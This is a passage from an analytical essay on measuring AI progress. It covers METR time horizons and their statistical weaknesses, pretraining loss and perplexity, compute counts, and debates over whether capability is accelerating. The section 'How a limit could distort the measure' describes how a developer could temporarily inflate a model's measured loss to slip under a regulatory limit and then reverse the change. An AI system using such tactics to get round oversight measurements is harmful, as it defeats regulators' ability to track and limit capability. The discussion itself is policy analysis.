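In this version, α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It turned out to be close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes.

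Suppose the slope is 0.6 per doubling in general but only a fifth of that in the flat region. The chart would show the same tenfold rise for a model whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours as for one whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes. But the first model's success rate on 30-minute tasks would rise from 50% to 88%, while the second model's success rate on 3-minute tasks would rise from 50% to only 60%.

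To check that the bend wasn't a quirk of the sample, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results for the fifth. They also built a second version in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

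The problem therefore affects only one stretch of the existing chart, roughly the period of GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. It is more serious for a lasting record, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, and the function could turn flat or steep again. Nobody can find out by timing people, because f depends on how often models succeed. A flat stretch between 100 and 1,000 hours would show up only after several models had passed through it, and until then a modest improvement would look like a tenfold leap.

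### Ability without hours

The same analysis suggests that a scale like the MCI can add a measure of ability that needs no conversion into time. The analysis gives each model an ability α, which Nguyen and Fithian call a Rasch ability, after a simple form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope. When they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two sets of values almost matched, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR's figures matched these abilities more closely than they matched the corrected time horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculated.

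METR's straight-line method may therefore have been measuring ability but expressing it in minutes. Each model's ability is estimated from its results on every task, so a flat stretch that affects only some tasks does little harm to the estimate. The error enters when that ability is converted to a single task length.

A capability scale can also cover tasks that no human has been timed on, because the results of several models show how hard a task is for models. But its scores are harder to interpret than time horizons, which are expressed in hours of human work. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it needs a unit set by convention and links between tests. Publishing both figures lets readers see whether a jump in hours comes with a similar jump in ability.

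### How much the human times can be trusted

METR's standard calculation treats the length of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those lengths. A length can be uncertain because there were few attempts, because failures were ignored, or because nobody succeeded and an estimate was used instead.

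The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their ranges grew 14% wider when uncertainty in the human times was included, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In the earlier example, with successes at 1, 2 and 4 hours, suppose the fourth person gave up after 8 hours. Counting that attempt as 8 hours would raise the task's length from 2 hours to 2.83, or by 41%, and 8 hours is a minimum because the person never finished.

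The largest effect came from a systematic error. If METR's workers as a group were faster or slower than they should have been by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 4-hour horizon could really be 1.7 or 9.2 hours.

An error of this kind doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. If every length is double its true value, a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours is really a rise from half an hour to 8 hours, and both are four doublings. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still gives the right amount of warming.

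The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to test this. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, a task recorded as 16 hours would have taken the slower group 32. A rise from 1 hour to that task's length would then be five doublings instead of four. If the rise took 16 months, the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4.

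The lengths assigned to individual tasks can also be far off. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reports that METR's data gave a length of 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. HCAST is one of METR's task collections. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, replied that an interpretable measure needs a lot of data. He said that good tasks are very expensive to create, so the team had made as few as it could while keeping acceptable margins of error, and it had already spent more than $150,000.

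### Whose hours they are

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without any background in it. METR accepts that its task lengths probably overstate the time needed by an expert who does similar work every day, and recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer 2 hours. A maintainer who has known a program for years might fix a bug in 20 minutes that would take a newcomer half a day.

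This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the chart as a comparison with experienced staff, but it makes the unit depend on a group of people. To repeat the measurement in ten years, METR would need newcomers of similar skill, working with similar tools, and it may struggle to find them. Its trial of late-2025 tools broke down partly because developers didn't want to risk being assigned to work without AI.

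Office work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. The first objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks lack realism. METR largely agrees. It reports that models did worse on the messier tasks in its original collection, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using a scoring program. It also says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs with an 8-hour day.

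Data from companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's longer figures were estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even if the gap were a tenth as large, a 40-hour task on the chart would correspond to only 10 to 12 hours of real work.

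### Why 50%?

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and requiring a higher success rate gives much shorter horizons. The model with a 4-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 71 seconds at 99%.

METR says it couldn't accurately measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. It would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR also finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher levels.

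The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% figure, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. An improvement on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon. For example, if the model with the 4-hour horizon improves at such tasks, its 50% horizon might rise to 4.5 hours while the fitted slope flattens from 0.6 to 0.5. Its 20% horizon would then rise from 20 hours to 31, but its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to 40, even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

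Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also complicate horizons at success rates other than 50%. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they make METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. If a typical task of a given length has an 80% chance of success, but half the tasks of that length are harder than typical by 2 units of log-odds and half are easier by 2, their chances are 35% and 97%, which average 66%. At 50%, the same spread gives 12% and 88%, which still average 50%. METR fits its curve directly to the successes and failures, which already include results from the hard tasks, so the tenfold figure depends on Moss's own statistical model. But the example gives a better reason for choosing 50% than the one METR offers, because the effects of harder and easier tasks tend to cancel out there.

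*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes dropping the fixed percentage and instead comparing models with the success rate of people at each task length, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this view, requiring 50% success on a task that only 30% of people finish holds the model to a higher standard than people. METR has played down its data on human success rates because participants had little incentive to persist with long tasks. That is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the recorded times less reliable. If only the quickest people finished a long task, their times would make it look shorter than it is.

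### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends at different levels, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. METR therefore accepts the criticism that its chart describes a narrow field, but replies that the pattern of growth extends further.

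For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own study, which found a low correlation between the two for understanding video, and a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found little connection across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon in such fields, but it barely helps predict which tasks a model can do.

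Climatologists can combine land and ocean readings in one average because a degree is the same in air and in seawater. Two tasks that each take a person an hour, such as programming and watching video, may differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a combined time horizon for "AI" would depend on how much of each kind of work was included.

### A physical unit for tasks, not for ability

The numbers on METR's chart are in units of time, which physicists define precisely using the radiation of caesium atoms. They measure how long some people took to do some tasks. To estimate a model's ability from these times, METR also needs the logistic curve, the choice of tasks and the relation between human time and difficulty for AI, none of which is physically defined.

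A mercury thermometer similarly represents temperature as a length, the height of its column, though temperature isn't itself a length. Equal distances along the tube correspond to equal steps in temperature only to the extent that mercury expands evenly. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of time horizons where the equivalent assumption fails. A model with an 8-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as a model with a 4-hour horizon can, at the same success rate. That ratio of task lengths is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model is twice as capable, or that going from 4 hours to 8 is as large an advance as going from 4 minutes to 8.

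Measuring in hours still gives METR's series an advantage over a composite index. METR's standard method fits each model separately, so a new model doesn't change the values of old ones, and the series' unit doesn't depend on the gap between two products from 2024 and 2025. If the task lengths prove wrong, METR can correct them and recalculate. It already fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026.

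But extending the series requires ever longer tasks, and people have to complete them to measure how long they take. If four people each do a 40-hour task, they spend 160 hours in total. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would go from 40 hours to 640 in a little over 14 months. One person would need 16 working weeks for a single task of that length, slightly longer than it takes the horizon to double again. For the tasks that matter most, METR would then have to chart an expert's estimate of how long the work should take instead of a measured time.

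## Would a record of training loss or computing power be more stable?

METR needs people to work through ever longer tasks as models improve, but measuring pretraining loss requires no human workers, question writers or graders. A developer gives a newly pretrained model text it hasn't seen and calculates how well the model predicts each next piece. The developer can use the same text for every model it builds.

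### Loss and perplexity

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the calculation takes the probability it gave to "chocolate". Pretraining loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

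L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84.

This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.32 in this example, which means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.32 equally likely tokens.

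Loss also has a meaning outside AI, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. With a loss of L per token, a text of N tokens can be stored in about N × L / ln 2 bits. At a loss of 0.90, a 1,000-token text takes up about 1,300 bits, or 162 bytes. A bit will mean the same in 2050 as it does now, but we can't expect the same of the unit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

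Loss has no maximum score at which models would cluster, but it does have a floor above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. Pachocki concedes that the floor is unknown and, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), that small reductions close to it would correspond to large leaps. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.68 to 0.64. If the floor is 0.60, the model has removed half of its avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it has removed only about a tenth. Equal reductions in bits therefore don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability.

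### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the test text as a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had held out of training. The table shows some of the values, with the advances that Pachocki associates with them:

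| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Pachocki favors loss because developers have used the same measure for years and new abilities have reliably followed when it fell, while task benchmarks quickly saturate. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

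He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2 and the average uncertainty is that of a coin toss. He doesn't know what those abilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The right-hand column of the table describes abilities after the fact, and a limit at 0.70 would be a judgement about acceptable risk, like the two-degree target.

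Pachocki says limits on AI models should rest on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers could be allowed to go beyond a limit after reaching a milestone, such as building a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

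### Gains that loss misses

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists four of the OpenAI models he compared, with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

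| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. The best scores on Epoch AI's similar but not identical scale have been rising by about 14 points a year, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

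GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two finished models by loss puts them in the wrong order. Although its unit is exact, loss therefore isn't even an ordinal scale of finished models' ability.

Training loss can miss progress for years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Anyone following loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress while its models were learning to reason. Since early 2026, however, loss has fallen much faster than before while the composite measures have stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

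A record can be valuable even if it covers only one cause of a change. The Keeling curve, for example, is useful even though it leaves out methane. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and said limits on it would be a natural part of many schemes for slowing AI development. Loss could serve as a record of pretraining, as long as it isn't treated as a record of AI capability.

Even before reinforcement learning, a model with a lower loss doesn't always give more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% each time and is right on seven, for a loss of 0.63. The other gives its preferred answer 99% and is right on eight, but its two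 confident mistakes raise its loss to 0.93.

### How a limit could distort the measure

Developers usually want their models to look good on a test, but under a limit on loss, a developer would benefit from making a model look worse. Kaplan warns that the way a company organises training or formats the test can change the measured loss.

A developer could crudely raise its model's measured loss by reducing the probability of every correct token by a tenth and spreading the difference over the wrong ones. This adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reversing the change after the test would fully restore the model. An inspector with full access to the model could probably catch this. The inspector would find it harder to object if the developer postponed some of its training on code until after the measurement, since the developer might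 have legitimate reasons for doing so.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could sabotage perplexity on a particular dataset, but thought it was harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own problems with alignment, meaning getting models to do what people intend. Developers could also use the waiting period to find better training methods, then make a larger jump in capability once the limit was lifted. Anthropic instead plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

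Gaming and a shift to reinforcement learning matter more for a limit than for a historical record. As long as no penalty depends on the number, a developer has good reason to measure loss honestly, because it uses the result to plan its own training.

### The tokenizer problem

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and developers use different ones. Suppose one tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another divides it into 1,250. A model using the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, and a model using the second has a loss of 0.72:

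1,000 × 0.90 = 900

1,250 × 0.72 = 900

Both models encode the passage equally well, yet the second appears 20% better. A 20% fall from GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 would give 0.79, so a change of tokenizer could look like about four years of OpenAI's progress. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* similarly notes that changing the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use, is enough to reduce perplexity.

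The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.225 per character. When Davidmanheim pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic use different tokenizers, several defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this wasn't hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but the developer has to publish the number of tokens or make the adjustment itself.

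The problem may also affect OpenAI's series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually divides a text into fewer tokens, so each token contains more information and is harder to predict. If o200k produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 with the old tokenizer. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01, and part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would come from the change of tokenizer.

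### A small private text

OpenAI tested its models on code that outsiders can't see. A model is therefore less likely to have memorised the text, but no independent group can repeat the measurement. The company acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible.

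A small sample is less of a problem for comparisons than for absolute values, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. A bigger problem is that the text is all code from one company. If OpenAI trained later models on more of its own code, they would learn its naming habits and predict the held-out files better, even if they had not improved at anything else.

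Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on collections of text from different years to find out which collection produced the best results. They ruled out comparing the models' losses on a fixed text, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Instead they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. Frontier developers also change their training data from one model to the next, so their models' losses on a fixed text may not be comparable.

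Anthropic's curve can't settle these doubts about OpenAI's. Because each company measured its own models on its own code, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, according to oaoage. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. It doesn't separate the possible causes, which include the companies' training methods and the difference between the two sets of code.

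To put both companies on one scale, someone would have to test their models on the same text, which neither had used in training. If the text were published, it would soon end up in training data. An outside laboratory could keep it private, but would then need access to the companies' pretrained models, which are among their most closely guarded products.

### Computing power as the carbon dioxide of AI

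Carbon dioxide is a cause of warming, and the Keeling curve is useful without being a record of temperature. The nearest counterpart in AI is computing power, or compute. Researchers usually count the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. For pretraining, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

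Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. People can count operations, as they count molecules, without deciding what intelligence is, and the count has no upper limit.

But outsiders have to estimate the count, because companies seldom publish the figures that go into it. The comparison with carbon dioxide also breaks down as developers find better training methods. A molecule of the gas absorbs the same infrared radiation today as it did in 1958, while an operation achieves more each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that reaching the same capability takes a sixth of the compute. At that rate, a fixed 10²⁶ operations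 would have these effects:

| Years later | Equivalent operations with the original methods | Operations needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, the same amount of compute does what would have taken 36 times as much at the start. A chart of operations would show a flat line over that period. Regulators would have to cut a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations to a thirty-sixth to keep it equally strict.

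Effective compute is compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, but that factor is very uncertain. Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. Over two years that comes to 3.5, about a tenth of the 36 implied by sixfold yearly gains.

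The two estimates needn't contradict each other. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with public methods and models far smaller than those at the frontier. They also think better designs mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. But anyone correcting a compute record has to choose between such estimates, and Ho and colleagues derived theirs from benchmark scores. A record corrected with their estimate would depend on the same tests that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

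Stein-Perlman prefers limits on compute to limits on perplexity. A METR staff member, speaking personally, took the opposite view, because gains in efficiency appear to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects those gains when they improve pretraining.

A compute record also needs a rule about which operations to include. Besides pretraining, companies use compute for reinforcement learning, experiments and running finished models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that new laws rely largely on the assumption that more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to methods such as longer reasoning when a model is used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than twice as high on the mock competition paper with a large reasoning allowance as without one, though the count of training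 operations is the same for both scores.

Companies could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company divides its compute among different uses, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If two models used the same number of operations and the newer one had a lower loss, the difference would have to come from better methods or data rather than a larger training run, at least on that text. But competitors could also use such a chart to see how efficiently OpenAI trains its models. Pachocki writes that publishing even the losses "took some consideration", because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

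## Can these measures show whether AI progress is speeding up?

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, while composite measures of finished models have stayed on their earlier trends. Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up therefore depends on the measure. Comparing rates also requires a scale on which equal intervals represent equal amounts of progress, so the choice of units matters too.

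### The same data, straight or curved

Suppose four models come out six months apart, with time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours:

| Month | Horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours but perfectly steady when measured in doublings. Better data wouldn't show which measure to use, because both columns describe the same four results. The choice depends on whether going from 4 hours to 8 is a bigger advance than going from 1 to 2.

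Some statements about speed avoid this problem. If the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, its doubling time has shortened, whatever scale is used. But the problem does affect the further conclusion that capability is growing faster.

A smooth change of scale can create or remove a gradual acceleration, but not a sudden one. If a time horizon grows by 1 hour a month until it reaches 4 hours, then by 2 hours a month, its growth measured in doublings jumps at that moment from 0.36 a month to 0.72. The pace doubles on both scales because an extra hour equals the same fraction of a doubling just before the break as just after it. In practice, a sudden break is hard to tell from a gradual change, because the frontier provides only a few new data points a year, each with a wide margin of error.

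The horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so if models improved at a constant rate, their horizon would appear to surge through that range and then slow down.

### The argument that capability has no good axis

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that all the existing measures put models in roughly the right order, but that the distances between models come from the method of measurement. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the distances depend on the assumed logistic curve. He argued that time horizons, which are measured in hours, have the same problem. If hours measured capability directly, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, which raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

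Lewis also describes one way a false acceleration could arise. People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. Suppose ability rises steadily by one unit a year. The log-odds of success then rise by 0.6 a year on an older test with a slope of 0.6, and by 0.9 a year on a newer test with a slope of 0.9. Anyone who treated the two tests as equally steep would wrongly conclude that progress sped up by half when models moved from the old test to the new one. ECI estimates each slope separately, which should remove the effect, but the correction depends on how accurate the assumed curve is. Many of the newer tests also cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the models that developers were building at the time.

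METR's horizons might have the same problem. METR took its shortest tasks from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the first collection to the second. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

One reply is that agreement between measures can justify a scale. If several measures with different weaknesses show a change at the same date, it is more likely that the models changed than that all the measures went wrong at once. Sippel and colleagues found the cold error in early ocean temperatures this way, by comparing them with land readings. The reply works only if the measures have different weaknesses, and Lewis argues that ECI and time horizons may not.

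Another reply is that we can trust a scale if trends on it predict new results. Such predictions are some evidence for a scale, since a badly distorted one would probably not produce straight lines that last for years. But a forecast of a model's horizon in doublings is exactly as accurate when converted into hours. Successful forecasts therefore show that progress is regular, and they favour one scale over another only to the extent that we prefer the scale on which the pattern is simplest.

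### Epoch AI's test with held-out data

The most careful attempt to detect an acceleration by forecasting is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming. To each it fitted eight curves:

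| Curve | Progress it describes |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A rising pace, with an adjustable exponent |
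| Exponential | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | A pace that becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line does, even when the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the results up to a cutoff date and measured its errors on later results, then added one more result and repeated the test. The main comparison used errors from the six months after each cutoff. The researchers also checked whether removing single observations changed the ranking of the curves, and whether more frequent releases could be mistaken for faster progress.

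On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it is or how it will continue.

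WeirdML was the exception, where a straight line predicted best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may not have reached this kind of work. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Lewis sees this result as mild support for his own account, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and doesn't join old benchmarks to new ones.

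The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They also overlap. For example, the mock competition paper OTIS Mock AIME counts towards both ECI and the mathematics index. The comparison between curves depends on the scale used. Epoch AI converted horizons to logarithms before fitting the curves. In plain hours, a straight line would have fit poorly even if the doubling time had never changed.

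### Conflicting signals in late 2026

By December 2026 people had three sets of results to argue about, and they pointed to different dates:

| Series | Apparent break | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times as fast |
| ECI and METR's capability index (MCI) | None at that date | – |
| Anthropic's internal version of ECI (AECI) | October 2025 | About 1.9 times as fast |

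The sevenfold figure comes from Cotra, Denain and their coauthor Tom Cunningham, who fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's published losses, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take under five months at the later pace and nearly three years at the earlier one.

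Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten. Small changes in the earlier slope change the ratio a lot because that slope is so small. With the later slope held at 0.156, the ratio is 4 if the earlier slope is 0.039 and almost 10 if it is 0.016. It would be safer to say that OpenAI's loss went from barely falling to falling quickly.

There may be a mundane reason for that. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining. gw also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this reading, OpenAI solved its training problems and applied a backlog of ordinary improvements within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks it should be the default unless another explanation is better.

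The idea fits the longer record quite well. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in late 2026, an average of around 0.04 a year, with most of the fall at the end. The idea can also be tested, because a backlog runs out. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, catching up won't explain it. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. If that is confirmed, a backlog at OpenAI can't be the full explanation.

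### Why the index might miss a break in loss

On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch between loss and the capability indices. They published it as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Techkoll stresses that they present it as a hypothesis.

A model can improve by predicting text better, which lowers its loss, or by getting better at turning longer stretches of written work (output tokens) into a right answer, which may leave its loss almost unchanged. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of improvement raise a model's score. The researchers think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

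In a hypothetical example, a company's models gain 2 ECI points from better prediction and 12 from better use of tokens in 2025, then 9 and 5 in 2026. The index rises by 14 points in both years, while loss falls much faster in the second. This requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be a striking coincidence if the two were unrelated, but less so if the company had moved some of its limited researchers and chips from one to the other. Researchers could test the hypothesis by scoring old and new models with the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, a break in the trend should appear in 2026.

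There is already evidence that models can improve a great deal at a fixed loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He calculated the loss of each underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this formula:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

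The value of c, which shows how fast ECI rises among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. That is about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best models of this kind were improving. The other half was associated with lower loss. When two sources contribute about equally to an index's growth, a change in the pace of one may not noticeably change the pace of the index, although a sevenfold change would be hard to miss unless the other source slowed.

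Toby Ord has pointed out that OpenAI's chart shows loss on code, and that recent models train more heavily on code, so the loss could fall faster than general ability rises. Ivanov measured loss on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other text, and got much the same result each time, which makes this objection less worrying in general. It could still apply to OpenAI's chart, because the company may have changed its training data in ways that other developers didn't. OpenAI's change of tokenizer may also have affected its results.

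### METR's assessment of Anthropic

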